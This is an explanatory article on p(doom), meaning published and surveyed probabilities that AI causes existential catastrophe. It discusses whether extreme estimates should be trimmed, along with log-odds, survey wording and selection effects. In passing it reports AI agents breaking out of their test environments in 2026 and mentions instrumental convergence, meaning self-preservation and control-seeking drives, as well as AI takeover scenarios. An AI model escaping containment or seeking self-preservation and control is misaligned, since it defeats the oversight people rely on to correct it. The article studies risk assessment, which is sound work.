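# Extreme estimates of existential risk, and whether to discard or keep them

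## What it means to discard an extreme risk estimate

P(doom) is the usual name for a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term started as shorthand on the web forum LessWrong around 2009 and reached the newspapers in 2023. Public estimates run from effectively zero to near certainty. Anyone who collects them to find a plausible range has to decide what to do with the most extreme ones, which may be mistakes to discard or warnings from people who see something the others have missed.

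Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives one of the highest estimates. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites him at 99%, and TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* has him at 99.999999%. Even a single podcast interview produced two figures. Business Insider reported 99.9% within the next hundred years, while in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* the host introduces him as a man who says "99.99 and many more nines". When the host asked about the risk, Yampolskiy first wanted to know the time frame. Given a hundred years, he compared a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that its makers would have to write the most complex software ever without bugs on the first try, and that it would have to stay bug-free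 for a century while modifying itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has also given a very high estimate. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recounts that he told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and now runs AMI Labs, is at the other end. TechRadar gives his estimate as below 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. More recently he has avoided numbers. In *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), he calls any guess a wild one but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he was still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out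 humanity.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, brought the subject to a mass audience in September 2026 with a post saying that AI could kill all humans and that he personally puts the chance at ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). He added that present models pose little risk and that he worries about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. His number shocked much of the public but is ordinary among insiders. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists it alongside the 10–20% of the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk's figure of up to 20%, and the 25% chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives to things going "really, really badly". An extreme estimate, or outlier, is one far above or far below nearly all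 others in the same group. Hubinger is not an outlier among the AI engineers Fridman talks to, most of whom answer between 1% and 20%, but he would be in a group that mostly answers 0.1%.

### Different questions, different scales

These people's estimates differ partly because they are answering different questions. Amodei's phrase need not mean extinction. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years and Yampolskiy's covers a hundred, and the time limit alone can change an estimate a lot. A 10% risk per decade, if it stayed the same for ten decades, would come to 65% over the century (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The choice of event matters about as much. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, put the chance of extinction from powerful AI at about 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building it at about 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey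 and Segerie, 2025) counts a catastrophe as existential only if humanity cannot recover from it. The Black Death doesn't qualify, because Europe recovered after losing a third of its population. A totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove would qualify even if everyone were still alive.

None of this comes close to explaining the gap between 0.01% and 99%. Part of that gap is also hard to see in percentages but clearer in log-odds, the base-10 logarithm of the odds, p/(1−p). A probability of 1% has log-odds of about −2 and one of 0.01% has log-odds of about −4, although they differ by less than one percentage point.

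| Person | Stated figure | Event and time limit | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity; no limit given | below −4.0 |
| Hubinger | above 10% | AI kills all humans; ten years | above −0.95 |
| Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction; limit varies | −0.95 to −0.60 |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly"; no limit given | −0.48 |
| Yudkowsky | 99.5% | AI kills one named journalist | 2.3 |
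| Yampolskiy | 99% to 99.999999% | existential catastrophe; a hundred years in the interview | 2.0 to 8.0 |

On the log-odds scale, the published figures for Yampolskiy alone are six units apart, the same distance as from 0.01% to 99%. The extra nines in the higher figure probably don't come from any measurement. The scale also changes which estimates look extreme. In percentage points, a 99% estimate is 89 points from Hubinger's 10% and a 0.01% estimate is only about 10 points from it, so the 99% estimate looks much more extreme. In log-odds, each is about three units away.

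### Three jobs for a list of estimates

What discarding an estimate does depends on the purpose of the list. Suppose five people give 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 99%.

Someone may want to combine these estimates into one best number, which is called pooling. The simplest method, taking the average, gives 23% here. Trimming means dropping a fixed number or share of the highest and lowest estimates before combining the rest. Without the 0.01% and the 99%, the average falls to 5.3%. This large change comes from using a plain average. The median is 5% with or without the two outliers, so someone who wants a single number can often avoid the dispute by choosing a method that is less sensitive to outliers.

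Someone else may want to bound the plausible range. They can't switch to a method that is less sensitive to extreme estimates, because the lowest and highest estimates define the range. The five answers run from 0.01% to 99%, or from 1% to 10% after trimming. Changing the 5% answer to 2% or 9% would not affect either range.

The last use of the estimates is in a worst-case decision rule. A decision-maker who does not trust any single probability can work with a set of priors, meaning all the probabilities they treat as admissible, such as 1%, 5% and 10%, without claiming that any one is right. Under the rule called maxmin expected utility, they find each option's worst expected result across the set and choose the option whose worst result is best. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units, and a safeguard that removes the risk entirely would mean a loss of 30. With the trimmed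 set, going without the safeguard has a worst expected loss of 10, so the rule favours going without. Restoring the 99% estimate, which came from one person in five, raises that worst expected loss to 99, and the rule then favours the safeguard. Using the plain average of all five estimates, 23%, would not have reversed the decision. The near-zero estimate has no effect in this example, though it would for a plan that turns out worst when the danger is unreal.

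When pooling estimates, one can give a doubtful estimate a weight of 2%, so that it has only a 2% influence. A simple range or a set of priors has no weights, so an estimate is either included or excluded, and once included it has the same effect however credible its author is. This is why extreme estimates cause the most trouble where people want to be cautious.

### The case for discarding and the case for keeping

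The first argument for discarding an extreme estimate is that it may be a mistake. A respondent can slip a decimal point, misread the question, or write 99% to mean "very worried". Such errors carry no information about the true risk. Among many noisy guesses the highest will be very high by chance, so the existence of a 99% estimate is not evidence that the risk is 99%. Even people who give moderate figures do not claim much for them. Scribner notes that Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a "wild guess". The second argument is that selection distorts the estimates, because people who already fear AI have more reason to go into AI safety and to publish a number. LeCun told Forlini that many who work in the field "usually have an agenda to push". Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that the staff of AI companies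 sincerely hold their fears, but sees less reason to credit them with non-technical expertise, for instance about how wars work.

The case for keeping an extreme estimate is that one person may see a danger the others miss. Suppose nine engineers judge a bridge from its drawings and put the chance of collapse at 1%, but a tenth has been underneath and seen a crack. It would be a mistake to average the ten estimates or drop the tenth. A warning like the tenth engineer's is a tail signal, which is real information, unavailable to most estimators, about a rare and very bad outcome. Yampolskiy makes this kind of argument. If he is right that no one can keep a self-modifying system free of fatal errors forever, then colleagues who expect ordinary engineering to cope have overlooked something, however many of them there are. The warning can also matter even if the figure is inaccurate. *AI Experts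 on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the If Anyone Builds It online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, concedes that p(doom) numbers may be nowhere close to reality and asks readers to take them as experts reporting an emergency.

The cases for discarding and for keeping extreme estimates also apply to estimates near zero. A person can write 0% to mean "I find this silly", and a comparison with asteroids may be more a figure of speech than a calculation. Selection affects low estimates too. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were the least familiar with the concepts of AI safety research, while the most concerned knew slightly less about empirical machine learning. But a calm dissenter may also have examined the mechanism and know that an apparent danger is harmless. LeCun has a view of the mechanism, just as Yampolskiy does. He told Forlini that when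 AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, the cause was "leaky and horribly designed" containment and the incidents were "totally preventable". If he is right that such failures are always of this kind, the people at 10% have missed something. Kraus calls Yudkowsky's 99.5% premature, but also says it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory. Someone who drops the 99% and keeps the 0.01%, or the reverse, therefore needs a reason other than extremeness.

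### Why nobody can score the estimates

Forecasters of ordinary events settle such disputes by comparing forecasts with outcomes. If a weather service announces a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about ten of them, those forecasts are well calibrated. A common measure for a single forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score means a better forecast.

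Neither method works for extinction. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no record to calibrate against, and if it does, nobody will be left to record the result. Grey and Segerie conclude that learning from failure is impossible by definition. An existential catastrophe short of extinction would leave witnesses, but they could not establish that the loss was permanent.

Survival is the only outcome anyone could score, and the scores would mislead. If the catastrophe does not happen, the Brier score is p², so the lowest estimate always wins. Someone who gave a 0% chance of disaster to a coin toss with the planet at stake would, after a lucky toss, outscore the person who said 50%. Survival is also very weak evidence for choosing between most of the estimates. If humanity is still here in 2036, a person who put the risk for the decade at 10% will have given that outcome a probability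 of 0.90, and a person who put it at 0.01% will have given it 0.9999. Ten years of survival would therefore favor the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.11. Survival would be much stronger evidence against a near-certain forecast. If humanity survived a century, that would favor a 0.01% estimate of the century's risk over a 99.99% one by a factor of about 10,000, but the evidence would come too late to help anyone choose between them now.

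The evidence on what to do with extreme estimates is therefore indirect. Surveys show how much answers vary between people, how stable each person's answers are, and who declines to answer. Forecasting tournaments also let us check accuracy. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record on short-term questions) disagreed widely about extinction, but they also forecast nearer events whose outcomes are now known. Other fields provide bold forecasts, both alarming and reassuring, that can be compared with what happened. Statistical theory helps us work out how far one outlier can move an average or a range, and when a lone dissenter is likely to know something others don't. Decision theory addresses how to act on the estimates. One difficulty is that dropping a dissenter because they are very probably wrong amounts to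 treating the small probability that they are right as zero, which is one side of the philosophical dispute over fanaticism.

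## How far survey answers spread, and how much of the spread is response error

The 2022 XPT gives the clearest view of the spread, because all its participants answered the same questions over the same few months. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 (defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive) at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Those medians differ by a factor of eight, but answers within each group differed far more. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding several people who entered exactly zero. Most of the 29 AI experts answered between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two others answered far below that range. The middle 90% of the tournament's answers ran from roughly one in a million to 37%.

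Carelessness can't be the whole explanation. Participants received background material, wrote out their reasons, debated in teams for months, and could earn money for persuading others. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the tournament, reports that few of them still changed their minds. Someone would probably have caught a misplaced decimal point during the debates. Any errors left in the XPT answers are more likely to be ones the respondents would have stood by, such as a habit of never going below 1%.

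A percentage scale hides most of this disagreement. On a chart ten centimetres tall that runs from 0% to 100%, the median superforecaster's answer is about 0.4 millimetres above the bottom edge. The 44 or so lower answers all fall within that gap, so the superforecasters who gave them appear to agree. On a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten, answers of one in a thousand and one in a billion are six steps apart.

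The logarithmic scale has its own faults. Zero has no logarithm, so an analyst must either leave the zeros out, which understates the spread, or replace them with an arbitrary tiny number. The scale also enlarges noise at the low end. Few people have a feel for the difference between one in a billion and one in a trillion, yet someone who types three extra zeros without much thought moves the answer by three orders of magnitude. By comparison, someone who wavers between 60% and 90% changes the odds by less than one order of magnitude. Some of the eleven orders of magnitude among the superforecasters may be such noise. That would fit the pattern for nearer deadlines, where the AI experts' answers on extinction by 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude. Nearly everyone thinks the near-term risk is smaller, so more of the answers are tiny probabilities, which people find hardest to tell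 apart.

### Percentages against odds

FRI also ran an experiment that asked members of the public for the total risk of human extinction by 2100. When the question asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million. The first figure is 1.5 million times the second, a result that surprised the researchers. Before this experiment, the public's 5% could have been taken as independent support for the XPT experts' median of 6% for extinction from all causes.

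Both answers may well express the same thought, that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely. On a form that asks for percentages, 1% is the smallest number that comes naturally, but after a few examples of rare events, one in a million no longer feels strange. So answers of 1%, 5% and one in 30 million can all be artefacts of the form. The experiment can't show which median is closer to the public's real view, or whether the public has a view that precise. It has less bearing on the very high estimates, because nobody writes 90% for lack of room for small numbers. If 90% is an error, it has some other cause.

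The researchers changed the answer format and the examples at the same time, and commenters on FRI's announcement disagreed about which change had affected the answers. One expected the format to matter even without the examples, because people see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. Another suspected the examples and proposed a replication to test this. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and the other would answer in odds after seeing common ones, such as the 1 in 6 chance that a die lands on five.

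Whether the effect carries over to experts matters more for the published figures. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought it would be weaker because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The critic who had raised the point agreed about the direction but didn't think this settled the matter. If odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, the employee would be right, but the published estimates would still be far lower, and the median AI expert might have answered 1 in 50,000.

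Some indirect evidence suggests that settled views resist outside influence. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard, where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction and Kestin put counterarguments to him. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of those who had heard only a little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. That favours the employee's view, but ten people is a very small sample, and hearing an argument is different from filling in a different form. Someone can be quite sure that extinction is "very unlikely" without having a settled number for it.

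### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Much of the public debate rests on an older and larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues gathered forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

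A minority of high answers produces that gap. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of these answers ran from 0% to 70%. The half of the researchers at or below 5% can contribute at most 2.5 points to the mean, so the upper half must average more than 27%. The top twentieth, about 66 people at 70% or above, contributes at least 3.5 points, more than a fifth of the total. At least as many people answered exactly zero, and the mean would barely change if they had all written 0.01% or one in a billion instead. A headline that "AI researchers" put the risk at 16% therefore mostly reflects the answers of the worried half, and the mean can't show how unworried the others are.

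AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defends it in its *FAQ* by noting that four different wordings produced similar medians, three of 5% and one of 10%. This is evidence that the median doesn't depend on a single phrase. But all four wordings asked for probabilities, so none tested the change that shifted the public's answers so much.

Two details also weaken the defence a little. First, the median was 5% whether the question set a limit of 100 years or no limit. Researchers might sensibly believe that the whole danger falls within the next century, or they might have written down a small round number without thinking about the period. Second, the 10% came from the version that asked only about extinction or disempowerment through humans' inability to control AI. That is one way for the broader event to happen, so it can't be more likely than the broader event. Different researchers answered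 the different versions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but the figure was probably higher because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

A direct question may also prompt people to form an answer they didn't have before. For *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most, and existential threats did not dominate the replies. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes the harsher criticism that the 2023 survey leaned towards an alarmist perspective. The replies to the open question are compatible with the 5% figure, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about surveillance, but they make it more likely that many people who answered 5% came up with the number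 on the spot.

### Rounding, definitions and deadlines

Some question formats make rounding almost unavoidable. The AI Impacts surveys also asked people to divide 100% among several outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. A respondent who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million must enter 0.0001% for that outcome and adjust the other boxes to match. Most people would write 0% or 1%. Kestin and Soares offered seven bands, the lowest being "under 5%", labelled "very unlikely or impossible". At least half of the XPT superforecasters would have ticked that box, even though their estimates differed by orders of magnitude.

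Differing definitions are a bigger problem, because they can make two people who agree completely seem far apart. The best current figures come from LEAP, the repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began in 2025. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the medians from the ninth wave, which ran in May and June 2026. FRI asked about several kinds of harm and about two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

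| Event | Deadline | Respondents | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 62% |
| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years, slow progress | 2050 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 1% |
| The same, rapid progress | 2050 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 5% |
| The same, slow progress | 2100 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 2% |
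| The same, rapid progress | 2100 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 10% |
| The same, no scenario given | 2100 | XPT AI experts, 2022 | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | XPT AI experts, 2022 | 3% |
| Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | none | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |

Nearly every event in this table could be called an AI catastrophe, but the events differ widely in severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, sets the threshold at losses such as a million deaths or $100 billion. Its panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of reaching that level between 2025 and 2030. The median LEAP expert gave a 1% chance by 2030 to an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, even if AI progresses rapidly. One person could consistently give both answers, because the second event is far more severe.

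A strict definition can also make people seem less worried than they are. In one project that brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it, existential catastrophe meant extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. Collapse required world output below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. One reader who feared an AI takeover objected that this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk they expected, because machines could take control without shrinking the economy or killing most people.

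Deadlines and conditions tend to get lost when people repeat an estimate. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists two estimates from 2026 that are higher than Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and gave no deadline in the interview Klainerman cites. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, provided there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The 70% applies only under that condition. If Williams gave the condition a 40% chance and put the risk at 5% otherwise, the overall estimate would be 31%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's ten-year estimate accurately but a few lines later turns it into a chance of destruction by 2030.

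The risk by a later date can't be lower than the risk by an earlier one, so it's possible to check whether answers grow sensibly with the horizon. The XPT's public sample gave medians for extinction through nuclear war of 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Taken at face value, this means no risk between 2030 and 2050, but it's more likely that people chose the smallest whole number twice. The superforecasters' medians for AI rose from 0.0001% by 2030 to 0.38% by 2100, a 3,800-fold increase over a period about ten times as long. This is coherent if dangerous AI is decades away, and in 2022 they doubted that human-level AI would arrive by 2050. The LEAP experts' medians for rapid progress are 1%, 5% and 10% for the same three dates. That is about 0.2% a year until 2050 and half that afterwards, a pattern one would hope for from people who thought about the dates.

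People who report surveys can also misread the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP results, in *Introducing LEAP*, because of an error over a question that asked panellists to predict other people's judgements rather than give their own probability.

In the newest survey of AI researchers, from autumn 2026, more than half of those who answered favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This result cannot be converted into a p(doom), because someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% can both want a slowdown, and someone who puts it at zero may want one because of jobs or cyberattacks. An advantage of the question is that people can answer it without choosing between 0.1% and 1%.

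### Whether the numbers measure anything

Some critics think these estimates are meaningless. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) asks what a sensible estimate would look like. He recalls that when pundits made forecasts too vague to be wrong, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tied each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited. That method cannot be used to test a forecast that everybody will die. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that combining many such hunches only turns a lot of baseless numbers into one. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Grace and colleagues concede that there are signs their respondents are not accurate forecasters across the range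 of questions.

The objection that these numbers measure nothing is too strong, though if it succeeded it would remove LeCun's estimate along with Yampolskiy's. If people wrote down numbers at random, one person's answers to different questions would be unrelated. In the XPT they were closely related: participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. So the numbers measure something about the person. Some people may have a considered view that civilisation is fragile, while others may use the scale differently and never go below 1% for anything. Only the considered view would be information about the risk.

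Comparisons between scenarios are probably more reliable than absolute estimates. Someone with no idea whether to write 0.1% or 10% can still have good grounds for thinking that rapid AI progress is several times as dangerous as slow progress. FRI found that the median expert's estimate for 2100 was five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, and optimists and pessimists gave the same reason, that society would have less time to adapt. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, against roughly 30% in the slow one. These differences may be exaggerated, because people who see two scenarios side by side will feel some pressure to give them different numbers.

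Harford also describes a project that partly answers his own complaint, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), which involves Tetlock. In it, AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens. They can do the same with the LEAP question about 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If no such event has occurred by 2050, that will count against the experts' forecast of 62%. But human extinction would kill eight million times as many people as a disaster with a thousand deaths, and forecasters who are accurate about small disasters may be wrong about much larger ones.

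Harford still doubts whether swapping estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. Tetlock was trying to get away from verbal forecasts because nobody can hold a vague forecaster to account. In this case, though, numbers may be only slightly better than words. If members of the public write 5% on one form and 1 in 30 million on another and mean "extremely unlikely" both times, their answers are more precise than their beliefs.

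A survey that asks each person once cannot show how much of the spread in answers is response error, because measuring that requires asking the same respondents more than once. Kauk asked 241 AI models the 2023 question five times at each setting. Only about 54% of the variation among single answers reflected lasting differences between models and settings, and the rest was variation between runs. Averaging the five runs raised the stable share to about 85%. The models' answers also varied far less than the researchers' did, with a median of 10% and nine in ten models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published estimates, so a narrow spread does not prove that respondents know the answer.

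It is harder to ask people the same question five times, but a survey could ask each expert for a percentage and, some weeks later, for odds. An expert who answers 0.0001% and then one in a million has a number in mind, whereas one who answers 2% and then one in ten million does not. The same check would work for high answers such as 95%. The public's answers to FRI are good reason to think that some extreme estimates in the surveys are artefacts, but these look identical to considered judgements in the data. Trimming the top and bottom 5% of answers would remove both.

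## Who gives extreme answers in surveys, and who gives none

Rounding, wording and carelessness can distort survey results, and so can who answers. A selection effect is a distortion caused by differences between the people who give estimates and those who don't. In surveys on AI risk, it affects both ends of the scale. Someone who already fears AI has a reason to go into safety work, and after a few years counts as an expert on the danger. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible has little reason to study it, and may delete the survey or refuse to give a number. Philosophy of religion has the same problem. Most of its specialists believe in God but most philosophers don't, so a poll of the specialists is a poor guide to what philosophers in general believe.

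### Two worried panels

Some of the highest recent answers from a professional group come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25%, the mean was 34.1%, and the range was 5% to 95%. Nine of them (15%) answered 70% or above.

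These figures differ somewhat from p(doom) because the question did not mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war and engineered diseases, and because respondents read "disempowerment" in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

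The respondents had also passed through several filters, since they had chosen to work on existential risk, been invited by the organisers and consented to publication. The organisers acknowledge that the sample probably leans towards people who already thought these risks deserved attention. One critic guessed that the guests represented only about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He objected to inviting people partly for their views, having them read memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then reporting what "leaders" think. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. Other critics wanted more academic machine-learning researchers, who would probably have lowered the median, and more people from Yudkowsky's institute, who would probably have raised it.

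The audience at the Harvard event of March 2026 gave even higher answers. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The question used that survey's wording about extinction or disempowerment, but added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Harvard publicised the evening mainly to its Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to the bookshop's mailing list, under the title of Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares recruited nobody individually. About 180 people came, 129 answered the first questionnaire, and 89 answered both. Half of those 89 worked outside academia and another 15% were retired.

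Selection can't take all the credit for that gap. The added assumption probably raised the answers, the audience chose from seven bands instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years. A second question allows a fairer comparison, because three groups saw identical wording. It asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the event 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The dates still differ, but wording can't explain why people who came to a talk at Harvard were more than twice as likely to agree as the university's own undergraduates. (Only four of the 89 were undergraduates.)

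### The people who give no number

Some sceptics decline on principle to give a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a probability needs either a record of similar events or a tested theory, and that extinction by AI has neither. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from the thousands of small ones observed. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of AI extinction as an academic exercise, but they don't want governments to act on them. People convinced by this argument give no estimate, so they don't appear in lists of estimates.

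Others describe the risk in words instead of numbers, as Gary Marcus did when he called extinction "pretty unlikely". The philosopher David Thorstad, when pressed in 2021, gave an estimate of 0.00002% for existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. Readers on LessWrong were incredulous, but he would not have been in the most sceptical tenth of the XPT superforecasters. Several surveys have covered people who work on AI safety, but apparently none has covered people who think the risk is negligible. It would still be wrong to count missing answers as zeros, since a person can also refuse to answer because they have no idea whether the risk is 0.1% or 30%.

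A survey can reduce self-selection by hiding its subject until people have agreed to take part. Grace and colleagues told the researchers they invited in 2023 only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, and offered them $50. They used public records to compare 369 people who had responded with 589 who had not. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but this probably had little effect on the results, since industry and academic respondents had the same median estimate of 5%. Only about a tenth of respondents had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so most were not enthusiasts.

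These checks are reassuring, but they compare careers, not opinions. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, and about 47% of those who answered the main extinction question put the risk at 10% or more. The share among everyone contacted would be 7% if all the nonrespondents had given lower answers, and 92% if they had all answered 10% or more. Neither extreme is believable, but the published figure depends on the assumption that the 85% who didn't take part would have answered like those who did.

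An open question, like the one in the UCL survey, gets replies from people who would never volunteer a p(doom). In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses, without paying anyone (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). About 3% named existential risk as their main worry and another 4% named alignment and control. Among those who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) was inevitable, 5% named one of these worries, compared with 1% of those who did not. Someone who doubts that AGI will ever exist has little reason to form an opinion on whether it will kill everyone, let alone to join a panel on the subject. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that their sample is somewhat self-selected too.

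It isn't clear whether selection makes superforecasters' risk estimates higher or lower. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that superforecasters lean towards worry, because forecasting as a hobby overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk seriously. But forecasters who became convinced that the risk is high might have left for jobs in AI safety, and those who stayed would then be the less worried ones. Both may have happened, and nobody seems to have measured either.

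The people who run these surveys are not a random sample either. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was the speaker at the event he surveyed. Critics in Scientific American point to links between the 2023 survey's organisers and effective altruism. Grace replied there that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. The choice of topic is probably a bigger problem than bias in the analysis, because few people who dismiss the risk of extinction will spend a year surveying others about it.

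### Does ignorance make people calm?

Many people in AI safety explain low estimates by saying that the sceptics haven't read the arguments. The best-known evidence is a survey by Field, who emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also emailed about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his work. Respondents rated their knowledge of four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, including instrumental convergence (the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation) and scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors). They then rated how far they agreed with nine statements. Field used this agreement to measure concern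 and didn't ask for probabilities, so his results can't show who puts the risk at 0.01% or 99%.

Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. People who knew instrumental convergence better tended to be less inclined to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

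Field thinks scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. If so, sceptics give low estimates because they don't know the literature, and they would worry more if they read it. But causation could also run the other way. People who are already worried may seek out the literature, learn its vocabulary and sometimes make a career of it, while people who aren't worried don't read it. Both explanations would produce the same correlation between familiarity and concern in a survey that asks everyone once. A third factor, such as a taste for abstract arguments about the far future, could also lead people both to read the literature and to worry.

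Field's recruitment makes the second reading hard to rule out. Safety researchers were about 9% of the sample, but they rejected the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated more firmly than everyone else, by about 1.5 standard deviations. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, which seems plausible for people who study it, that alone would produce a correlation of about −0.19, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other 91%. Most of the finding could then come from about ten people recruited largely through a safety fellowship.

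The questions also test vocabulary more than understanding. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, yet 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Some respondents evidently accepted much of the idea without knowing what safety researchers call it.

The larger 2023 survey has the same pattern and the same ambiguity. Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, and those who had thought little about it gave 5%. Grace and colleagues discuss both readings and don't choose. (Their appendix also reports a much bigger gap on a related question, with 71% of those who had thought more putting over 10% on extremely bad outcomes, against 34% of the others. But it lists a median of 5% for both groups, which can't be right if 71%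 of one group were above 10%.)

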